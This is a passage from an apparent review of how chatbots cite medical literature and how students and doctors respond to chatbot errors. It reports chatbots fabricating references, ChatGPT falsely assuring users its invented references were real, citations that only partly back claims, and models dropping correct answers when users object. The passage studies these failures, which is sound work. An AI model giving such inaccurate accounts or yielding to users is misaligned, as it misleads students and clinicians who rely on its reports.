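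A paper's publication date is a poor guide to when the researchers tested the chatbots. Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, report that more than 80% of ChatGPT's citations were hallucinations. The paper came out in October 2026, but the researchers, a group of medical librarians, ran their tests in August and September 2024, mostly with versions of GPT-4o mini. They state that the study does not assess current performance.

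The fabrication rate also depends on whether repeated citations count. ChatGPT fabricated 125 of its 177 citations, or 71%. The rate rises to 81% if each distinct citation counts only once, because the chatbots repeated real citations more often than invented ones. For Microsoft's Copilot, the same change raises the rate from 42% to 73%. With repeats included, the rates were 63% for Gemini, 27% for Claude and 3% for Perplexity.

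The table lists results for ChatGPT in order of publication.

| Source | Published | Tested | Version | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | May 2023 | April 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 47% |
| Gravel and colleagues | September 2023 | February 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 69% |
| Sidhu and colleagues | March 2026 | August 2025 | ChatGPT-5 | 1.9% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | July 2026 | February–March 2026 | ChatGPT-5, search available | 7% |
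| Seifi and Seyfi | August 2026 | March 2026 | GPT-5.3, search off | 27% |
| Kutluay and Kondil | September 2026 | March 2026 | GPT-5.3, search on | 33% unverifiable |
| Ettien and colleagues | October 2026 | August–September 2024 | Mostly GPT-4o mini | 71% |

Anyone who read only the last row would think that ChatGPT had got worse since 2023.

A recent test can also involve an old model. De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, tested free chatbots on 24 and 25 March 2026 without logging in. They report that ChatGPT gave logged-out users GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024. They requested 90 references from each chatbot, and 46 of ChatGPT's and 71 of Grok's exactly matched a real article. Perplexity, which fabricated nothing in the surgical test, often invented whole references in this one. Students without an account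 may therefore get much worse references than the results for the latest models suggest.

None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra, so its fabrication rate is unknown. But the 2026 models that Topaz and colleagues tested without search still invented about a third of their references, so the problem has probably not disappeared.

### How to check that a reference exists

A student can check most references in a minute or two:

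1. Search for the exact title in PubMed, and then in Google Scholar if PubMed has no match.
2. Compare the title, authors, journal and year in the database with the chatbot's version.
3. Open the DOI or PMID and make sure that it leads to the same paper.
4. For a book or guideline, look on the website of the publisher or organisation that produced it.

If none of this finds the source, the student should not cite it. A librarian may be able to help if the source seems important. If the paper exists, copying the details from the database is safer than correcting the chatbot's version, since the mistakes are often in co-authors' names that look normal.

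Asking a chatbot whether its references exist does not verify them. When Gravel and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether two of its references were real, it answered that both were in PubMed and supplied links, but the links opened papers on other subjects.

A working identifier doesn't prove that a reference exists either, because it may belong to a different paper. Pastucha and colleagues found DOIs that were wrong only in the last digit and led to completely different papers. In Topaz and colleagues' test, one model gave the correct title of a heart study with the PMID of a paper on orthodontics. Seifi and Seyfi found working identifiers on three of the 85 fabricated references. An early example appears in *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in *JMIR Medical Education*. ChatGPT had invented an article in that journal and given two DOIs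 for it, both of which opened real but unrelated articles.

The reverse mistake is to reject a real paper because its identifier fails. In 12% of the responses in Topaz and colleagues' test, the title was real but no identifier led to the paper. A missing identifier is a slightly better warning sign than one that fails. Seifi and Seyfi found that 54% of fabricated references had no identifier, compared with 14% of accurate ones.

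When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, the share of links in the final answers that were confirmed dead fell below 1%. However, the tool tests only whether an address opens, so it would pass a DOI that leads to the wrong paper.

A reference that appears in another paper's bibliography may still be fake, because authors sometimes copy references without looking them up. *Citation Accuracy Challenges Posed by Large Language Models* (Zhang and Zhao, 2025) describes a made-up article on anaesthesia that other authors cited more than 400 times. Chatbots have made this worse. In an earlier audit of published biomedical papers, Topaz and colleagues found one on bladder surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. The student has to find the paper and read enough of it to see whether it supports the chatbot's claim.

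## Do the sources support what the chatbot says?

The sources do not reliably support what chatbots say. In a 2026 test that gave models the right medical guidelines, the evidence they quoted fully supported between 13% and 78% of their claims, depending on the model. Most of the other claims were partly supported. A partly supported claim is harder to notice than an invented reference because the source exists and covers the right topic.

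### How a real paper can fail to back a statement

Claim support means that the cited source backs the statement beside it. A reference can be correct in every detail without supporting the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four common problems. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Problem | Finding or advice in the source | Chatbot's sentence |
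|---|---|---|
| Added detail | The drug lowers blood pressure | The drug lowers blood pressure within two weeks |
| Stronger advice | Doctors may consider the drug | Doctors should give the drug |
| Wider group | The drug helped adults with diabetes | The drug helps adults |
| Cause instead of association | People who took the drug had fewer strokes | The drug prevents strokes |

In all four cases, the link leads to a real paper about the right drug. A student would notice the problem only by comparing the chatbot's sentence with the paper's almost word by word.

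### SourceCheckup

The first large test of claim support in medicine was SourceCheckup, an automated system that Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used to check chatbots' answers. It has four steps:

1. The system generates questions like those that people post on medical forums.
2. A chatbot answers each question and gives its sources.
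3. The system splits each answer into separate statements.
4. A language model compares each statement with the cited sources and decides whether they support it.

Suppose a chatbot writes that insulin moves potassium into cells and that doctors should therefore test the patient's blood every two hours. SourceCheckup would treat this as two statements. A physiology page might support the first without mentioning how often to test, so the answer would not count as fully supported.

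In an early version of the study, GPT-4's verdicts matched those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. According to Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. Whether a source supports a claim is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and small differences between models mean little.

The published version covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some conflicted with them. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements had no support, and nearly half of its answers lacked full support.

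Like fabricated references, GPT-4o's unsupported statements probably clustered in certain answers. If each statement had independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of answers with five statements would have been fully supported (0.7⁵), but slightly more than half of the answers were.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old. Even at the time, a narrower test gave a much better result. In *Evaluating GPT-4 Responses on Scars or Keloids for Patient Education*, 2,867 of GPT-4's 3,250 references were real, and 95.8% of the real ones supported the text. That share falls to 84% if the invented references count as failures. The test assessed only references, so a statement without one could not lower the score.

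### A newer test with the guidelines supplied

Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen models under conditions that should have made good citations easy. They chose four US guidelines, on heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and had a model write 222 questions answerable from them. Some asked for a fact, some described a patient, and some asked how to explain a treatment.

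Every model received the same guideline sections for each question, with instructions to answer in two or three sentences and put an exact quotation from the guidelines after each claim. Software checked that the quotations matched the guidelines, allowing for small differences such as capitalization. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judged whether the quotations were enough to support each claim. Two of the researchers checked 70 of its verdicts, and each agreed with about nine in ten.

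The table follows 100 claims from each of two models, using rounded percentages.

| Stage | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 100 | 100 |
| Had a quotation | 98 | 100 |
| Had an exact quotation | 98 | 98 |
| Had at least partial support | 98 | 98 |
| Had full support | 37 | 76 |

Both models quoted accurately, and their quotations were nearly always relevant, but some didn't cover the whole claim. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, fully supported 78 of 100 claims, slightly more than GPT-5.4.

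Some other small models failed at an earlier step. Only 69% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the guidelines, even when small differences were allowed. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, so it was unclear which source belonged to which claim. It had the lowest share of fully supported claims, at 13%.

### What partial support looks like

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised telling a patient about low-dose aspirin, taken from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. Its quotation covered the dose and the purpose, but not the 12th week. In another answer, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 gave the doses of two statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), but its quotation named the drugs without the doses.

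Both details agree with standard US guidance, so a claim can be correct even when the quoted source does not support it. A supported claim can also be wrong if the guideline is out of date. But students have to memorise details such as starting dates and doses, and these quotations gave them no way to check them.

Claude Opus 5 gave exact quotations for 401 claims that the quotations did not fully support. In 347 of these, the claim added details like those above. In 40 others, the claim was stronger than the recommendation it was based on. None of its claims contradicted the quotation.

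Claude Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences contain more details that need support, but this explains only a small part of the gap. If Claude's claims had been as short as GPT-5.4's, about 45% of those with exact quotations would have had full support instead of 38%. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 77%.

The missing evidence was usually in the guideline sections that the models had received. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched those sections, it found enough further passages to raise the share of supported claims to 85% for Claude Opus 5 and 93% for GPT-5.4. Software confirmed that these passages were in the guidelines, but no second judge confirmed that they supported the claims, so the true shares may be lower.

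Support was incomplete partly because Zhang and colleagues had asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage". When they asked instead for a passage that supported every point in the claim, full support rose to 54% for Claude Opus 5 and 88% for GPT-5.4. Students can make the same request, but it doesn't guarantee full support.

The exact percentages are also less certain than they look. Both models did better when the researchers repeated the test, averaging 41% for Claude Opus 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4 over three runs. Both scored lower when Grok 4.3, a stricter judge, did the scoring. But GPT-5.4's rate was about twice Claude Opus 5's whichever model did the judging.

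### When the chatbot has to find its own sources

A student's chatbot normally has to search the whole web, which brings in worse sources. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models with web search 11,200 real questions from 28 online communities covering medicine, law, programming, personal finance and other subjects. They then compared the models' sentences with the pages cited, for more than 760,000 citations.

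Researchers found that 30.6% of citations misrepresented the cited page, and that 27.1% led to an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. Claude Haiku misrepresented 12.3% of its sources, but 30.1% of them were unsuitable. GPT-5 misrepresented 42.3% of its sources, but 8.0% were unsuitable.

On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, so a student who compared only the answers would have seen no difference. But the Claude models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, which did not support most of the sentences that cited them.

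The 30.6% figure may be too high. Seo and colleagues judged the citations with GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, although it agreed well with human judges on a sample. Most of the failures were sentences that seemed to have no basis in the cited page. In some of these cases, the researchers' software may have copied only part of the page, or a second citation may have supported the sentence. The figure for unsuitable sources, however, may be too low, because the software could not open many forum pages, which are often poor sources.

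Between 71% and 96% of answers had at least one citation with a problem, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet misrepresented only 13.1% of its sources, but it gave nearly 13 citations per answer, and 63% of its answers misrepresented at least one source.

References that a model recalls from memory seem even worse. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 40 medical questions, apparently without web search, and checked the references that matched a real paper. With ordinary citation styles, 43% to 56% of the claims had no support in the cited paper, and GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o. When the researchers asked for PubMed numbers alone, that share rose to 96% for GPT-4o and 86% for GPT-5. In one case, GPT-5 cited a paper on imaging in keyhole surgery for a claim about skin moisturisers.

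The checking model had only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed support that appeared only in the full text. That could explain some of the failures with ordinary citation styles, but not the citation of a paper on keyhole surgery.

### Why a citation may not show where a statement came from

A chatbot can produce a fact from its training and then cite a page that happens to support it, though readers may assume the fact came from that page. Researchers call a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the model used the source to produce the statement. A citation added afterwards can therefore be correct without being faithful.

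van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to see how it decides whether to cite. They gave it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, along with a document. They ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. The instructions were to cite the document only if it was relevant.

The researchers then copied parts of the model's internal calculations from one run into the other to find out which parts made it add a citation. One important part detected that the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The calculations at the point where the model produced the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than the researchers had expected.

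They could also change how the model cited without much effect on its answers. By strengthening the parts involved in citing, they restored more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out. This suggests that the decision to cite can be partly separate from how the model produces the answer.

If larger chatbots work in a similar way, they could cite a page about beta-blockers and asthma for almost any sentence on that topic, including a wrong one. That would fit the partial support Zhang and colleagues found. However, van Dort and Heuss studied one small model and very simple questions, and they did not trace how it produced its answers. Nobody has shown that the products students use work this way.

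A student checking a single fact needs only a correct citation, even if the model never used the source. Faithfulness, meaning whether the model based its answer on the source it cites, matters more when the student can't check, because the citation is then the only sign that the answer rests on evidence.

### Human authors misquote their sources too

Chatbots should not be held to a standard that medical journals fail to meet. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations in medical journals had an error, including 11.9% with a major one. It counted any statement attributed to a source as a quotation, with or without quotation marks. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) calculated a lower rate by dividing the errors by the number of statements checked instead of the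 number of references. Resnik and Hosseini cite a more recent figure of almost 17%.

Clinical guidelines also contain such errors. Jin and colleagues used their checking model on about 57,000 guideline statements, each with one reference, and it flagged about 5% as contradicting the source. Two people reviewed 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed the contradiction in 32. This suggests that around 1.5% of all the statements contradict their source. One guideline cited a trial as evidence that exercise before knee replacement improves physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial had found no lasting benefit.

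GPT-4o's 30% rate of unsupported statements is therefore closer to the human rate than it first appears. The comparison is rough because the journal studies looked for errors, while SourceCheckup also counted true statements that the source didn't cover.

### Which sources do chatbots choose?

Even a source that fully supports a statement may be a poor reason to believe it. If a chatbot writes that a new drug lowers blood pressure, a news page about the drug or the manufacturer's website would support the statement, but the news page may leave out the side effects, and the manufacturer wants to sell the drug. The original trial gives the size of the effect and describes who took part, but another trial may have found something different. A guideline is normally based on all the trials and compares the drug with the alternatives, so it is usually the best place to start for a question about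 treatment.

Across all subjects in Seo and colleagues' test, 29.2% of the chatbots' citations were to blogs and social media, 21.1% to companies, 17.5% to official institutions and 8.8% to research. Most models cited unsuitable sources nearly twice as often in fields where bad advice can do serious harm, such as medicine and finance, as in other fields.

Sidhu and colleagues had three clinicians rate the sources that chatbots cited in August 2025 when answering common questions about surgery. The table shows the average ratings when the researchers explicitly asked the chatbots for references.

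| Chatbot | Average source quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 Think | 4.49 |
| Perplexity Research | 4.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.74 |
| Grok 4 | 3.72 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 2.39 |

Just over half of ChatGPT-5's references were to health information websites, news pages or blogs. Nearly half of the references from ChatGPT-5 Think, which spends longer on its answers, were to journal articles. A student could therefore get much better sources by changing one setting.

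This result seems to conflict with Seo and colleagues' test, in which GPT-5 chose good sources. The results probably differ because the two teams used different settings. Seo and colleagues reached the model through OpenAI's developer interface, where it may have behaved more like ChatGPT-5 Think. They also found that models from the same company chose similar types of source, which suggests that the company's search system affects the choice more than the model does.

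The types of sources also varied by topic in Sidhu and colleagues' test. Answers about cancer cited more journal articles and charities, while answers to a question about weight-loss surgery cited more health information websites. Most sources were from the US or the UK, so students elsewhere may get guidance that doesn't apply in their country.

### Do paywalls skew the choice?

Many medical journals charge for access, and a chatbot usually can't read an article behind a paywall. In Sidhu and colleagues' test, most of the chatbots that searched gave references that were free to read at least 95% of the time. This doesn't prove that paywalls affect which sources chatbots cite, because most health websites are free anyway.

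A better test compares the papers a chatbot cites with those it should have found. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this using 20 new reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that searches for all the trials on a medical question and summarises those that meet its criteria. In July 2026 they asked three chatbots with web search for original studies on the questions those reviews covered.

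| Chatbot | Share of Cochrane's studies found per answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.3% |

Free access to a study made no significant difference to whether a chatbot found it, once the researchers had accounted for the study's size, age and number of citations. The odds that a chatbot would find a study rose by 50% with each doubling of the number of participants. Large trials are usually more reliable, so this tendency is acceptable for a student who needs a few good papers, but it could hide disagreement between large and small trials.

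Paywalls had a much bigger effect in weather research. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked two AI agents to find 102 articles that mention a particular weather pattern. OpenAI's Codex found 42 without a university library login and 82 with one, while Anthropic's Claude Code found 15 without the login and 79 with it.

The two results are compatible. Many of the weather articles mentioned the pattern only in passing, so the agents had to search the full text. Medical trials usually have a free PubMed abstract that states the treatment and main result, which is enough for a chatbot to find them. Paywalls in medicine may therefore have less effect on which trials a chatbot cites than on how much of each trial it can use. An abstract often leaves out details that a student needs to judge a trial, such as how many patients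 dropped out.

### Using a chatbot's sources to practise appraisal

Students learning to appraise evidence need to ask why a source deserves trust. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions that readers tend to confuse when given a list of links: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the intended use. A link indicates only that a source exists, and sometimes even that is wrong.

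In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, doctors in the US and the Netherlands said they checked a chatbot's references by looking at how reliable the source was, and that this gave them a sense of security. This check is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the source supports what the chatbot says. The unsupported details about aspirin and statins both came with accurate quotations from respected US guidelines.

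A student can check whether a source supports a chatbot's sentence by breaking the sentence into parts and looking for each one in the source. In the aspirin example, the parts are the drug, the dose, the starting date and the purpose, and the starting date is missing from the quotation. The next step is to search the rest of the guideline before rejecting the claim, because the missing detail is often elsewhere in the same document. Asking the chatbot for the exact passage makes this faster, provided the student then searches for those words in the source itself.

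This is good practice, since students have to make the same comparison when they read a journal article. But GPT-5 made between 19 and 36 claims per answer in Jin and colleagues' test, which is too many to check in an evening's revision. It makes sense to start with doses, thresholds, treatment recommendations and anything the student plans to cite.

Checking a chatbot's sources doesn't teach a student to find evidence, because the chatbot has already selected them. Even if every trial cited in an answer supports its sentence, other relevant trials may be missing. A typical answer from GPT-5.5 omits more than a third of them. A student who wants to know what the trials show as a whole should start with a systematic review, such as one from Cochrane, and can then ask the chatbot to explain any difficult parts.

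## Can students tell when a chatbot is wrong?

Students often can't tell, especially when the topic is new to them, because judging an explanation takes the knowledge they came to the chatbot for. A student who already knows that insulin moves potassium into cells will notice if a chatbot writes the opposite, but one who is still learning this has to go by weaker signs, such as whether the answer reads well, fits the lecture and comes with references.

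Researchers have surveyed students about whether they trust chatbots, tested whether they can find errors, and measured whether wrong advice changes their own answers. The results can differ a lot, because a student may distrust chatbots in general and still miss a particular error, or suspect an answer and follow it anyway.

Over-trust means relying on an answer more than its reliability warrants. Researchers use the term automation bias for following a machine's wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a second form, in which people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. A student makes this second mistake if they read "beta-1 selective blockers do not affect the lungs" and never ask about asthma.

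### Do students say they trust chatbots?

Survey results are mixed. *Exploring the Ethical Implications of ChatGPT in Medical Education* reports that 80% of 200 medical students were confident in the medical information ChatGPT gave them. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* reports that 75% of surveyed health students in Saudi Arabia accepted that language models may produce incorrect information, and 72% said they would not blindly trust what the models produce.

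These results are compatible, since a student can be confident in most answers while knowing that some are wrong. But students who doubt an answer don't always check it, and many ChatGPT users in the US survey often skipped checking. In Alazzawi's interviews in London, half of the students felt they relied on ChatGPT too much. They described turning to it for answers by default and thinking less critically as a result.

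### Can they spot an error?

There is little direct evidence on whether students can tell when a chatbot is wrong. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* reports that Waldock and colleagues found medical students identified AI errors with only 56% accuracy, even after training. How bad this is depends on how many of the answers had errors. If half did, guessing at random would have scored 50%.

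The students Alazzawi interviewed thought experience helped in detecting inaccurate answers, which the more junior students found difficult. Their impression is plausible, but it was not measured, and it comes from only seven preclinical and eight clinical students. A survey from ChatGPT's first year, *Using ChatGPT for Clinical Practice and Medical Education*, found a similar difference between students and doctors. Students were satisfied with answers that followed the textbook and sounded authentic, while experienced doctors noticed problems such as treatment plans that did not account for the individual patient, an omission that is hard to see without knowing what the plan should include.

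Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, looked at whether students know when a chatbot has misled them. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, 185 second-year students ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. When the students rated how much the AI had influenced them, both those who had improved and those who had got worse gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy hadn't changed. The students could therefore tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but apparently not whether their answers had improved.

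More students gained than lost, and the weakest students gained the most. But every student used the chatbot, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case twice.

### What happens when the explanation is wrong?

The most relevant experiment for tutoring deliberately gave some students wrong explanations. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 111 medical students into three groups of 37. The students had finished their foundational courses but had not started their main hospital placements. All of them answered 25 questions in the style of the US licensing exam. One group had no help, one saw correct AI explanations and one saw misleading ones.

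The researchers made the explanations similar in length and format. The misleading ones often drew a false conclusion from accurate facts, as chatbots tend to do when they are wrong. The table gives the results from Solan's news report on the trial, *AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (2026).

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
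|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Students who saw misleading explanations chose the wrong answer that the explanation promoted about 64% of the time (they answered incorrectly 91% of the time, and 70% of those errors were the promoted answer). Students who saw no explanation chose the same answers about 20% of the time. The most persuasive explanations led 82% of students to the promoted answer, and the less persuasive ones led 42%.

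Correct and incorrect explanations raised students' confidence by the same amount. Students given correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Misled students were about equally confident in both, so they could not have used doubt to decide which answers to check.

The students found these questions very hard. If each had five options, guessing would have scored 20%, almost exactly what the group without help scored. The results therefore apply best to students who know almost nothing about the topic. Oddly, correct explanations barely helped, so the trial may not be a good model of tutoring.

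Teng and colleagues conclude that the risks of plausible misinformation outweigh the benefits of correct explanations for novices. In this trial, a misleading explanation took away 12 percentage points and a correct one added only 2, but chatbots give many more correct explanations than misleading ones. If a share p of explanations is misleading, students break even when 2 × (1 − p) = 12 × p, which gives a p of about 14%. Below that rate, a chatbot would leave students slightly better off on average. This break-even point is very uncertain because the 2-point gain could be due to chance, and if the true gain is zero, any misleading explanation is a net loss.

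### Students who kept their own answer

Another randomised trial seems to contradict this one. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After students chose one, they saw a message, attributed to ChatGPT, arguing for the other. Students changed only about 15% of their choices, and a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes made no difference.

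The researchers also calculated the "weight of advice", which is 0 when people ignore advice and 1 when they adopt it completely. It averaged 0.15, half the usual figure of 0.30 in earlier research on advice-taking, so the students seem to have given ChatGPT less weight than people usually give an adviser.

Timing probably explains much of the difference between the trials. Kıyak's students had committed to a diagnosis before they saw any advice, while Teng's had the explanation in front of them as they answered. Kıyak's students were also further into their training and could make sense of the cases. An ordinary study session is closer to Teng's trial, because students usually ask a chatbot about something they don't understand and have no answer of their own to defend.

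The second trial also didn't test whether students could spot errors. Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who ignored ChatGPT was not necessarily right to do so. The students may have been sceptical of AI or just reluctant to change their minds.

### Do doctors do better?

Even doctors with training in AI follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

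One of the cases in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) was a woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a muscle test that was not in the case. A careful reader could have caught this error without knowing much neurology, by comparing the recommendation with the case. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a disease usually has no such text to compare with the answer.

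Doctors given error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose recommendations contained errors in three cases. If those three cases account for the whole difference, accuracy on them was about 29 percentage points lower. The gap may have been larger among doctors who read the errors, since about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because everyone took it.

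Experience seems to offer some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the clearest evidence, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

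| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups did almost equally well. A student and an expert using the same chatbot might likewise look equally competent until it makes a mistake.

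*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found much the same pattern among people who read X-rays, again with an image-analysis AI rather than a chatbot. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 percentage points for both students and all participants combined. Wrong feedback lowered it by 9.6 points for students and 4.8 points overall.

People can also get the first half of a task right despite a language model's error, then follow the error in the second half. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, doctors training in radiology classified breast images and then recommended what to do next, with risk estimates from a language model that were sometimes wrong. When the estimate was wrong but they had classified the case correctly, they still changed their recommendation to fit the estimate 19.4% of the time.

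These results probably understate how easily an error would mislead a student, because doctors know more than students. In other ways they overstate the problem. The researchers planted errors in half of the altered group's recommendations in Pakistan and in 30% of the later mammograms, far above the error rates of current chatbots on exam questions. The doctors also had a time limit, whereas a student revising at home can check a textbook.

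Rarer errors, however, may be harder to catch. The ten correct mammogram suggestions were meant to win the radiologists' trust, and a chatbot that has been right for weeks is likely to win students' trust too. None of the experiments with medical students compared different years of study, so it is unknown how much of an expert's protection against being misled by wrong answers students gain before they graduate.

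### Do fluent wording and citations make errors more convincing?

Many researchers think that fluent writing makes people accept errors. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026), a review of earlier studies, warns that users may accept fluent and apparently credible answers uncritically, particularly if they lack the expertise or time to check them. This is likely, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested it directly. A good test would give students the same error in polished and in clumsy prose. Teng and colleagues showed that well-written explanations raise confidence whether or not they are true, but didn't vary the quality of the writing.

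An explanation can also make a prediction more persuasive. In a *Nature Medicine* study from August 2026, primary care doctors and people without medical training judged pictures of skin lesions with different kinds of AI help, including explanations written by a language model. In some situations the explanations may do more harm than good, according to DHInsights (2026). MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the effects also depended on the user's expertise.

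The evidence about citations is better. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with links to its sources. It ran on Llama 4 Scout, a model that anyone can download. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions about skin disease. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer.

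CORA raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But their reactions depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported its answer.

| Situation | Doctor's best response | Saw a supporting citation | Saw none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right | Switch to CORA's answer | 76.9% did (93 of 121) | 34.0% did (17 of 50) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong | Keep own answer | 34.8% did (8 of 23) | 92.0% did (23 of 25) |

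When CORA was wrong and no citation seemed to back it, the doctors almost always kept their own answers. When a citation did seem to back it, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

It is reasonable to give some weight to a supporting source, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions for which most of the doctors saw support, compared with 65.8% of the others. But support was almost as persuasive when it was misleading.

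Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers had supporting citations, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The researchers told the doctors to judge support separately from whether the answer was right, but people can't entirely do that. The lower row of the table is also based on only 48 decisions.

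Students would probably be easier to persuade than these doctors, who knew the field and had to examine every source before continuing. Seo and colleagues note that ordinary users rarely open the pages a chatbot cites. A student who doesn't open the link may take the citation itself as support. Chanda and colleagues did not test this, because all their doctors saw the sources. But a citation alone would be a poor reason to trust a claim, since the sources chatbots cite often fail to support all of it.

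### Can a student's errors and a chatbot's errors compound each other?

Some hope that chatbots will catch students' mistakes, which works best if the two tend to make different ones. Suppose a student is wrong on 30% of questions and a chatbot on 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 3% of questions. If the chatbot is wrong on a quarter of the questions the student gets wrong, both are wrong on 7.5%. When they give the same wrong answer, there is no disagreement to make the student check it.

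According to the newsletter *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026), a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add to each other rather than cancel out. Chanda and colleagues' figures support part of this argument. CORA was wrong on 44 of the 215 questions that the doctors had initially got wrong (20%), but on only 48 of the 521 that they had got right (9%). CORA did not know the doctors' answers, so some questions are probably hard for both people and models. A chatbot's second opinion is therefore less reliable on the questions that doctors get wrong, where they most need it.

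Models may also make the same kinds of reasoning errors as people. Petrova (2025) reports in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* that a study in *NEJM AI* found human-like cognitive biases (systematic errors in judgement) in language models, and that many of these biases were stronger in the models than in practising doctors.

In a conversation, the student's mistake also becomes part of what the model works from. Models often build on a false premise in the question, or give up a correct answer when the user objects. Information the student leaves out can do the same damage. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support Systems on Medical Students' Case-Solving Performance* (Montagna, Chiabrando and colleagues, 2025) describes a class at a Milan medical school in the 2022/23 academic year. Sixteen final-year students in three groups solved the same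 case, one group using clinical guidelines, one the medical reference site UpToDate and one ChatGPT.

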